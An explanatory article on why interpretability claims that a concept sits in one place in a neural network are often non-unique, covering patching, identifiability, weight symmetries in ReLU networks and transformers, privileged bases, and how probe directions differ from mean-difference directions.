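# Non-uniqueness of concept localisation in neural networks

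## What it means to locate a concept uniquely

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps, whose settings (the weights) come from training rather than from a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those steps do. One of their most common results is a localisation, a claim that a given part of a network realises a given concept, such as the sentiment of a film review or the city in which a landmark stands. They tend to write "the refusal direction" or "the circuit" for some task, which implies that there is only one. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported. One common pattern was writing "the circuit" on the evidence of an intervention.

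### Where a concept could be

Most networks compute in layers. At each layer the network produces a list of numbers for the input at hand. That list is the activation, and each entry in it is a unit, or neuron. (A language model produces one such list per layer for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word.)

A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations geometrically. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Reading an activation h along a direction d means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products: d·h = d₁h₁ + … + dₙhₙ. With two units, the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (5, 10) give 3 + 8 = 11. Reading a single unit is the special case in which d has a 1 in that unit's place and zeros elsewhere. Several directions span a subspace, as two non-parallel arrows on a tabletop span the tabletop.

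In transformers, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer's components read from this vector and add their results back to it. These components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each token's vector separately. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out some behaviour.

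The choice of what to search over, such as single neurons, sets of neurons or directions, determines how many candidates there are. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out that one can test every neuron in turn. Testing every set of neurons is much harder, since n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to find them by optimisation. But concepts need not line up with single neurons, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A search over single neurons can therefore find one neuron that clearly scores best only because it considered so few candidates.

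### Probes, ablations and patches

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a network's activations, without changing the network. For example, a researcher might run labelled film reviews through the network, save the activations at one layer, train a classifier on them, and test it on new reviews. High accuracy supports the claim that a classifier can decode the concept from that layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that it does not show that the network uses the concept. Even the decoding claim needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports results for sentiment probes on BERT, an older language model, and on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. The probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random versions.

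An ablation removes a part of the network by overwriting its activation with zero, an average, or its value from another input. If the behaviour breaks, that is evidence that the network needs the part. But activations carry many kinds of information at once. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations reflect that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a part can hurt the answer by removing any of this information.

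Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched activation carries information about the landmark, since nothing else differed between the prompts. This supports the claim that the concept's effect can be changed at that location. Copying in each direction tests something different, and a part can pass either test while failing the other. Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient, while corrupting a value in a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

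### Interchange intervention accuracy

Patching can also test the stronger hypothesis that a network runs a particular algorithm and stores each intermediate result at a particular location. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two, stores their sum at location L, and then adds the third.

- Base input (1, 2, 3): the algorithm computes 1 + 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6.
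- Source input (4, 5, 6): its intermediate sum is 4 + 5 = 9.
- Base input with the source's intermediate sum: 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 once the activation at L comes from the source run.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of tested base–source pairs on which the patched network and the patched algorithm agree.

This is a stricter standard than getting the right answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that computes AND correctly on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that each of its two hidden units represents one input, and the network outputs "true" when the units add up to more than 1. The first unit holds 0.45 on (true, false), and the second holds 0.5 on (false, true). When the second unit's 0.5 is copied into the run on (true, false), the algorithm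 has two true values and outputs "true", but the network's units add up to only 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the IIA is 81.25%.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the measure from units to arbitrary directions and subspaces: rotate the activation, swap some of the rotated coordinates, rotate back. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this version to study how a Llama language model does addition. What IIA never does, in any version, is compare a hypothesis with its rivals. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, a high score for one explanation does not preclude a high score for an incompatible one. (It also matters how freely one may translate activations into the algorithm's variables; the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks encode concepts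 along directions, serves as one limit.)

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value uniquely under the stated assumptions. Suppose a scale can only weigh two parcels together, and it shows 12 kilograms. The parcels could weigh 10 and 2, or 6 and 6. Repeating the weighing would give a more precise total but no information about how it is split, so only the total is identifiable. All the pairs of weights that add up to 12 form an equivalence class, meaning a set of possibilities that this measurement cannot distinguish. Weighing one parcel alone would determine both weights.

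*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to interpretability. For a fixed network, behaviour, set of candidate locations and test, including its pass mark, the test identifies the location if exactly one candidate passes. If several pass, they form an equivalence class, and a paper that reports one of them has chosen it arbitrarily, however carefully it measured that one. More inputs of the same sort will not shrink the class, but a more discriminating test can. A longer list of candidates can enlarge it.

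Explaining a network means identifying *what* algorithm it runs and *where* that algorithm sits. Researchers start with either one, which leads Méloux and colleagues to ask four questions.

| Starting point | Question | What a candidate must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | Is the circuit unique? | Reproduce the full network's output on its own |
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | Is a given circuit's interpretation unique? | Assign the neurons logical roles that fit together at every step |
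| Propose an algorithm, then look for it | Is the matching algorithm unique? | Reach an IIA of 1 somewhere in the network |
| Propose an algorithm, then look for it | Is the place where a given algorithm sits unique? | Reach an IIA of 1 for that algorithm |

The answer to all four questions was no in networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of the same problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

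Any system has a coarse description and a fine one, and both can be true, so some non-uniqueness is trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally argues that interpretations cannot be unique because they depend on a chosen level of abstraction. But Méloux and colleagues hold the behaviour and the style of simplification fixed, and their rival explanations differ in which algorithm runs or where it runs, not just in level of detail.

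### Three situations that share a name

"Non-unique" covers at least three situations, and they have little in common apart from the word.

Two candidate locations are sometimes the same location described in different coordinates. For example, a concept might lie along the first of two units, in the direction (1, 0). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and adjust the weights that write to and read from these units so that every output stays the same, the concept lies along roughly (0.71, 0.71) and appears to be spread over both units. In theory the residual stream allows this rotation, which would make its individual coordinates arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that in practice they are not arbitrary, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm, rather than to the architecture.

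In other cases, several places actually carry the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X, either 0 or 1, goes to two nodes, A and B, which each copy it, and the output is "A or B". A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the behaviour. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both nodes but leaves the other two tied. Because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no criterion can break the tie without arbitrarily favouring one node.

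Forcing individual nodes to fixed values distinguishes the circuits. If A is set to 0, the full network still outputs X through B, but the A-only circuit outputs 0. If A is set to 1, the full network always outputs 1, but the B-only circuit still outputs X. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network in both cases. This better test therefore gives a unique answer, which is that the concept is located at both nodes.

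Results are less clear-cut in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave small language models two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer, Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their values from a question whose answer is the middle step usually shifted the model's preference to that step. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the riddles where patching the full group shifted the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the same shift in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

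The subsets need not each hold their own copy of Simba. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so when the model favours the right answer by only a small margin, many different combinations of modest effects can change it. Such pairs of subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 riddles where the margin was small and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

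The remaining possibility is that the test is too weak to reject wrong candidates. Yavuz also found an example of this in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer on capital-city questions by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. By the usual standards, that is a successful localisation. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons their values from *other* capital questions, the answers barely changed, because the neurons held nearly the same values whatever the question was. The model relies on that constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal represents any particular capital. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a related failure in circuits made of larger components, where ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made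 of neurons were far more specific.

### Monitoring, editing and explaining

Which of these situations one is in decides whether non-uniqueness is a nuisance or a serious problem, and that depends on the job.

Renaming is tolerable for a monitor that, for example, looks for signs that a model is about to refuse a request, because the monitor keeps working as long as it reads the same coordinates it was trained on. Duplicate locations are also tolerable while the copies give the same reading. A location that has passed only a weak test is dangerous, because the monitor may be tracking something that accompanied refusal in the training examples but may not accompany it in use.

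If two places in a model carry the same fact, the model may still output it after an editor deletes it from one of them, so the editor needs to find every place that carries it. Joshi and colleagues propose that different tasks need different degrees of identification. In their account, a yes-or-no classifier works under any invertible linear transformation of the coordinates, steering a model's behaviour requires the right subspace for the concept, and editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual element, separated from its neighbours.

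Opinions differ on whether an explanation needs to be unique. Méloux and colleagues allow that, on a pragmatic view, it does not: an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it, even if rival explanations exist. That seems right for an engineer with a narrow task, but it is much harder to accept when the explanation is supposed to tell an outsider why the model did what it did. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers circuit explanations filed with a regulator, varies seven defensible choices in the analysis, and finds that the evidence does not hold up under these changes. A regulator who receives only one such filing has no way to detect this.

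## Symmetries: the same network in different coordinates

A simple network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units that copy them, so h = (x₁, x₂). The output adds the two units, so its readout weights are (1, 1). The sum lies along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), spread evenly over both units, and neither unit holds it alone.

Now rotate the hidden activation clockwise by 45 degrees. The units then hold

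h′ = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2),

and changing the readout weights to (√2, 0) gives √2 × (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = x₁ + x₂, exactly as before. For the input (3, 5), the original units hold 3 and 5, the rotated ones hold about 5.66 and 1.41, and both networks output 8.

Ablating one unit at a time gives very different pictures of these two networks. In the original, zeroing only the first unit lowers the output from 8 to 5, and zeroing only the second lowers it from 8 to 3, so the sum looks distributed. In the rotated network, zeroing the first unit lowers the output to 0 and zeroing the second has no effect, so the sum looks localised entirely in the first unit. Yet the two networks give the same output for every input. A change like this, which alters the weights and internal coordinates but not the input-output function, is called a symmetry.

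The rotation works only because this layer is linear. Most networks also apply a nonlinear activation function to each unit separately. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose both networks apply a ReLU to their hidden units before the readout, and the input is (1, −1). The original network's units become (1, 0) after the ReLU, so its output is 1. The rotated network's units are (0, −1.41) before the ReLU and (0, 0) after it, so that network's output is 0.

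No change to the readout can repair this, because the ReLU has mapped two inputs that need different outputs to the same activations. The input (0, 0) also leaves the rotated units at (0, 0), and its correct output is 0.

### Which changes a network allows

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes survive a given activation function σ. An invertible matrix A survives if applying it before σ has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix B after σ:

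σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for every h.

The matrices A that pass form the intertwiner group of σ. For example, suppose A swaps two units and doubles one of them, turning (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 2x₁). Doubling before a ReLU is the same as doubling after it, so A passes with B = A. The 45-degree rotation from the earlier example fails.

| Activation function | Changes that survive | The matching change afterwards |
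|---|---|---|
| Identity (no nonlinearity) | Any invertible matrix | The same |
| ReLU | Reordering units, scaling each by a positive number | The same |
| Leaky ReLU (shrinks negative numbers instead of erasing them) | As for ReLU | The same |
| Sigmoid (squeezes every number into the range 0 to 1) | Reordering units only | The same |
| Gaussian bump, e^(−x²/2) up to a constant | Reordering units, flipping signs | Reordering only, since the bump erases signs |

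García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, add that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also permits nothing beyond reordering and rescaling.

Each member of the group gives a way to change the weights. Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by A changes its activation after σ from h to Bh. Multiplying the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ on the input side cancels this change, since B⁻¹Bh = h, so everything downstream stays the same.

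Each unit has a ray running from the origin along its positive axis, and Godfrey and colleagues proved that ReLU's group consists of exactly those linear maps that send this set of rays to itself. They also proved that if every map in the group sends some finite set of rays to itself, each of those rays must run along a unit's axis, in the positive or negative direction. The group alone therefore determines the unit axes. Godfrey and colleagues offer this as a possible justification for studying single neurons in ReLU networks. It justifies treating the axes as special, but it does not imply that human concepts lie along them.

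The group includes only the changes that work whatever the rest of the weights are, so a particular network may allow more. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four ReLU neurons that respond to points on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, each of those four points activates one neuron. If the preferred directions are all turned by 45 degrees, each point activates two neurons equally. A linear readout can recover the point in both cases, because every neuron has an opposite and ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. But no rotation, reordering or rescaling of the activations converts one code into the other. So even with ReLUs, the function alone may not determine whether one neuron or two carry a piece of information.

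Godfrey and colleagues tested their theory on small image classifiers. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to an accuracy of about 87%. Then they transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). They used either a random reordering and rescaling, for which the theory guarantees that the later layers can compensate, or a random rotation, for which there is almost never a perfect linear fix. Over ten trials per condition, the networks lost significantly more accuracy after the rotation. Ordinary training therefore recovered far better from the change that the later layers were guaranteed to be able to offset, even though the training procedure included no information about the symmetry.

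They also tested how much of the difference between separately trained networks these symmetries explain. They joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, with a single adjustable layer in between to translate. When that layer could only reorder and rescale units, the combined network stayed within 10 percentage points of the originals' accuracy at all but one of the layers they tested. When it could apply any linear transformation, the combined network nearly matched the originals. So reordering and rescaling explain some, but not all, of the difference between separately trained networks.

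(Equivalent networks need not be equally likely to come out of training, either. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, favours some rescalings over others even though all of them compute the same function.)

### Rotating the residual stream

Skip connections add a constraint, because when one layer's output is added to a later layer's, both have to be in the same coordinates. All the layers of a transformer share the residual stream, so any change to its coordinates has to be the same at every layer.

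Such a change exists. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the entire residual stream of a transformer that uses RMSNorm, an operation that rescales each vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. Take any rotation (or reflection) matrix Q and change the weights as follows:

- The embedding, which turns each token into its initial vector, applies Q at the end.
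- Every matrix that reads from the stream first applies Qᵀ, which undoes Q.
- Every matrix that writes to the stream applies Q to its result.
- The final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, first applies Qᵀ.

We can prove this by following the vector through the network. After the embedding, the stream holds a rotated version of the original vector. RMSNorm only divides by the vector's length, which rotation does not change, so the normalised vector is still a rotated version of the original. The first layer undoes the rotation and therefore computes exactly what it did before, with the same attention patterns and MLP neuron values. It then rotates its result and adds it to the rotated stream. The same thing happens at every layer, and the last matrix undoes the rotation, so the network's output is unchanged.

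Older transformers use LayerNorm, which breaks the symmetry because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Take the vector (3, 4). Subtracting the average gives (−0.5, 0.5), and a quarter-turn anticlockwise turns that into (−0.5, −0.5). Doing the quarter-turn first gives (−4, 3), and subtracting the average then gives (−3.5, 3.5), which points in a different direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the subtraction singles out the all-ones direction. But Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which turns a LayerNorm transformer into an equivalent RMSNorm one that can be rotated freely.

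They did this to shrink models. They rotated the residual stream so that most of its variation fell on a few coordinates, then deleted the coordinates with the least variation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on zero-shot tasks. So which coordinates of a residual stream can be deleted depends heavily on a rotation that doesn't change the function the network computes.

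### Symmetries inside attention heads

An attention head has its own, larger set of symmetries. It turns each token's vector into a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first attends to the second. Suppose the query is (2, 1) and the key is (3, 5), so their dot product is 6 + 5 = 11. If we double the first coordinate of every query and halve that of every key, these two vectors become (4, 1) and (1.5, 5), and their dot product is still 11.

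The general version uses any invertible matrix U. Replace the query weights W_Q with W_QUᵀ and the key weights W_K with W_KU⁻¹. The scores depend only on the product of the two, and in that product U cancels:

(W_QUᵀ)(W_KU⁻¹)ᵀ = W_QUᵀ(Uᵀ)⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ.

The same cancellation happens between the weights that produce a head's values (the information it copies) and the weights that write the result to the residual stream. Renumbering the heads also leaves the network's function unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) concludes that the query-key product and the value-output product together determine a head's behaviour. A claim about the third coordinate of a head's query therefore depends on the choice of internal basis, while a claim about which directions in the residual stream the head compares, or what it writes there, does not. *A Geometric Invariant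 of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) builds on this by describing heads only through quantities that don't depend on this basis.

Researchers who ignore this symmetry can produce rankings of attention heads that depend on it. One quick way to estimate which heads matter is to use gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes as each weight changes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves the attention scores unchanged but scales the two sets of gradients in opposite directions. Rescaling only some heads this way can reorder a ranking by gradient size without changing what any head does.

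Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which restricts the query-key symmetry. RoPE splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. This places a matrix between W_Q and W_K that depends on the distance between the tokens, so U cancels only if it commutes with that matrix. Mixing coordinates from different pairs would therefore change the scores.

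Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out exactly what query-key freedom remains under RoPE. Each pair of coordinates can still be rotated and rescaled on its own, which takes two numbers per pair. For a head with 64 coordinates, the query-key freedom drops from 64² = 4,096 dimensions to 64. The value-output freedom stays at 4,096 because RoPE does not affect values. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing models at lower numerical precision, searches for convenient rotations of the values but not of the queries and keys, on the grounds that too few of the latter remain to be useful.

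Tran and colleagues also proved that a single attention layer with RoPE has no other symmetries. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and the permitted changes turn one layer's weights into the other's. The proof assumes conditions that almost all weight settings satisfy. One condition, roughly, is that no two heads attend in the same way. If two heads attended identically and wrote the same information, any split of their combined contribution, such as 50–50 or 30–70, would give the same output, so the function would not determine how much each head contributed.

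A result for whole transformers would be more useful, but it is less clear that anyone has one. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, derive the same groups for heads and extend them to full models. They count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. (This matches a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and 64 coordinates per head, which gives 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648.) In GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the permitted changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other changes caused large errors. But their group for the full model is a product of separate groups for each layer, so it cannot include a rotation of the residual stream, which has to change all layers at once. Tran and colleagues write that they know of no complete characterisation across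 the layers of a deep model. It is therefore safest to read "complete" as describing the attention layers.

### Do single units mean more than random directions?

We can derive from the theory which axes the architecture singles out, but whether those axes correspond to anything a person would recognise is an empirical question. In the first well-known test of this, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated individual units in image classifiers, then did the same for random directions in activation space. Both kinds of collection looked coherent. On handwritten digits, for example, the images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the semantic information was in the space as a whole rather than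 in the individual units.

But they judged coherence by eye, and only for the few top-ranked images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this with a measurement. They assembled images in which every pixel was labelled for concepts such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the image regions where it was most active (the top 0.5% of its values) and compared these with the regions labelled for each concept. The unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the regions' combined area.

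Then they randomly rotated the 256 units of one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the angle. The rotations didn't affect what the network could do, because the next step can begin by reversing them.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The top images for a random direction may well share something, because a network tends to give similar images similar activations, but that is a much weaker property than matching a concept on a fixed list. For localisation, the count is the better evidence, even though 4% is a generous threshold. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed how many detectors they found but not how the networks ranked. A longer paper on the same method, *Interpreting Deep Visual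 Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), finds that for most concepts the best single unit also beats the best rotated one. However, this compares units with a random sample of directions, so it does not rule out that a direction chosen specifically for a concept would do better than any unit.

If ReLU makes the unit axes special, removing it should remove their advantage. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three larger image classifiers. In a standard ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the points they measured, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at those points, rotation slightly increased the number.

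This supports the theory, but the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than those with it, in any coordinates, so rotation could not reduce the number by much. The modified ResNet-50 is the more informative comparison, since ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in many ways besides the missing ReLU.

### Privileged axes in the residual stream

A few coordinates of a transformer's residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others, even though no activation function acts on the stream. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. In 2023, Anthropic investigated why a residual stream would have one.

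The study used a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those coordinates at some point exceeded a cutoff for extreme values. The researchers also used a test that needs no cutoff, based on kurtosis, which measures how much of a set of numbers' spread comes from rare extreme values. If concepts lie along random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If only one coordinate were nonzero, the kurtosis would be close to 1,280. The real activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

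The researchers then went through the possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike. The extremes remained and if anything became more pronounced.
- **Rounding in the forward pass.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make some axes more convenient than others. But when the researchers rotated the trained model's weights, its error barely changed. Retraining from a different random start made a larger difference.
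- **Rounding during training.** They trained models in which a fixed random rotation sat between the residual stream and each layer. These models learned just as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

In the last experiment, when every layer used the same rotation, the extremes reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, but they nearly vanished when each layer used a different rotation. The alignment therefore seems to build up when many layers train in the same coordinates.

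That left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, based on that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the coordinates that store the weights. The steps of plain gradient descent (SGD) don't depend on those coordinates. Anthropic did not test the explanation by replacing Adam with SGD, but a later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, did. It reports that a transformer with 12 million parameters developed the extreme coordinates under Adam but had no privileged basis under SGD. This result fits the explanation, though it comes from one very small model.

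So training can make the axes of a residual stream special even though the network's function does not depend on them. This supports localisation less than the ReLU results do, because kurtosis shows that some coordinates are unusually large but not whether they stand for a recognisable concept.

### Renaming a location

The main limit of all these arguments is that a symmetry changes the weights together with the activations, so it does not give one fixed network two locations for a concept. Reading the original activation h along a direction d gives the same number as reading the rotated activation Qh along the rotated direction Qd, because rotation preserves dot products: d·h = (Qd)·(Qh). In the opening example, the sum lies along (0.71, 0.71) in the original network and along the first unit in the rotated one, which is the same location in different coordinates. The first unit of the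 original network holds x₁, and it is wrong to report that it holds the sum.

The exception is when a symmetry leaves all of a network's weights unchanged, as in the "A or B" network from the previous section, but that is a case of duplication.

A symmetry undermines any claim that depends on the coordinates. Whether a concept occupies one unit or many depends on them unless something like a ReLU fixes the axes. The angle between two directions can also depend on them. For example, a concept has a write direction, along which it changes the activation, and a read direction, to which later computation responds. In a linear layer with two units, both might be (1, 1). If we double the first unit's activation and halve the weight applied to it, the write direction becomes (2, 1) and the read direction becomes (0.5, 1). The network still computes the same function, but the two directions, which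 were identical, are now about 37 degrees apart.

Rotations never change the angle between two directions, because they turn both by the same amount. How much we can conclude from an angle therefore depends on which changes count as harmless, and researchers who compare networks disagree about that. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) recounts the dispute. Raghu and colleagues argued that any invertible linear change is harmless, since the next linear layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such changes affect training, and that in a layer with more units than test inputs, this standard makes almost any two sets of activations equivalent. They preferred to allow only rotations and reflections.

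A transformer's architecture partly determines which angles between directions are meaningful. RMSNorm divides by the length of the residual stream's vector, and stretching the stream along one axis would change that length by different amounts for different inputs. Angles between directions in the residual stream are therefore tied to something the network computes. Angles between value vectors inside an attention head have no such constraint, because any invertible linear change of coordinates can be made there without changing the network's output.

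## Probing: why different directions predict the same concept

Symmetries change a location's label when the weights change. Probing adds ambiguity even when the network and its coordinates stay fixed, because two standard methods for finding a concept's direction can give different results from the same activations.

One is the logistic probe. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))), and training picks the weights w and the constant b that make these probabilities fit the labels best. The direction of w is the result. The other is the difference of class means: average the activations of the examples that have the concept, average those that lack it, and subtract. (Researchers also steer models by adding this vector to activations.)

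Suppose two units have activations h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n, where c is the concept (+1 if present, −1 if absent) and n is unrelated noise. The ideal probe is (1, −1), because subtracting h₂ from h₁ cancels the noise and leaves c. The difference of means points along (1, 0), because n has the same average whether or not the concept is present. Both directions are calculated correctly, but they are 45 degrees apart.

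The difference matters when someone tries to delete the concept by projecting out a direction, which means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. The probe direction predicts c perfectly, but projecting it out leaves c/2 + n in both units. If n follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of that remainder still gives the right value of c 69% of the time. Projecting out the mean difference instead leaves (0, n), which contains no information about c.

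The two directions differ because the mean difference m depends only on the class averages, while the probe also depends on how the units vary together. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of units varies together. When c and n each have a variance of 1, the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σ⁻¹m is (1, −1).

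Probes can also find intermediate directions, because researchers usually penalise large weights during training to stop the probe from fitting noise. For a probe fitted by least squares with a penalty of strength α, the direction in this example is (1 + α, −1). No penalty gives (1, −1), a penalty of 1 gives (2, −1), and a very large penalty gives nearly (1, 0) after rescaling. This routine training setting can therefore put the probe anywhere on the 45-degree arc between (1, −1) and (1, 0).

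### Classifier weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same example, in which one sensor picks up a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier gives both sensors equally strong weights, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate the source of the brain signal might cut the wrong tissue.

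The best classifier can even give the larger weight to a sensor that holds no information about the class. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in the first sensor, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated, so the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2).

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and distinguish it from the activation pattern, which gives the strength of the extracted signal in each sensor. They proved that each linear filter w has exactly one corresponding pattern if the part of the data that the pattern doesn't explain must be uncorrelated with the signal. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to Σw. In the two-unit example, Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0), so the ideal probe's pattern is the mean difference.

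Converting a filter to a pattern does not make the location unique, because different filters can have different patterns. The penalised probe (2, −1) converts to (3, 1), which is 18 degrees away from (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues point out that the pattern is only as good as the assumptions used to derive the filter.

In a neural network, the pattern estimates the concept's write direction, and the probe gives a read direction, meaning one along which a researcher can read the concept. The network may not use that direction. A later layer might compute h₁ − h₂, or use h₁ alone despite the noise, and the probe's accuracy would be the same either way.

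### When concepts occur together

The mean difference found the write direction in this example only because n was unrelated to the concept. Suppose a network adds a vector u to its activation when a photo shows an aeroplane, and a vector v, of the same length and at right angles to u, when a photo shows sky. If 90% of the aeroplane photos contain sky but 20% of the other photos do, the mean difference for "aeroplane" is u + 0.7v, which is 35 degrees away from u. Collecting more photos in the same proportions does not reduce this error.

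Regressing the activations on all the concept labels at once partly corrects this, because each concept gets only the part of the difference that the other labels don't account for. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) compared the two estimates on photos of objects, using a fixed image encoder, a small trained network that reduced the encoder's output to 256 dimensions, and labels for 256 concepts. The root-mean-square cosine between the directions of different concepts was 0.171 for mean differences and 0.111 for the joint regression on the same embeddings. Random directions in 256 dimensions would give about 0.063, so the regression removed roughly half of the excess overlap.

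The noise looks small next to that change, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.001 across five training runs. But the runs all used the same photos and the same labels, which a language model had assigned, so these figures don't capture variation from labelling errors or the choice of photos. The regression also can control only for concepts on the list.

The skewed directions made better detectors. Zhou and Gerych scored detection by the chance that a photo with a concept ranks above one without it. Mean differences scored 0.907, and their full method, which also retrains the small network to separate the concepts, scored 0.868. This makes sense, since sky in a photo is evidence of an aeroplane. We therefore can't choose between candidate write directions by how well they detect a concept.

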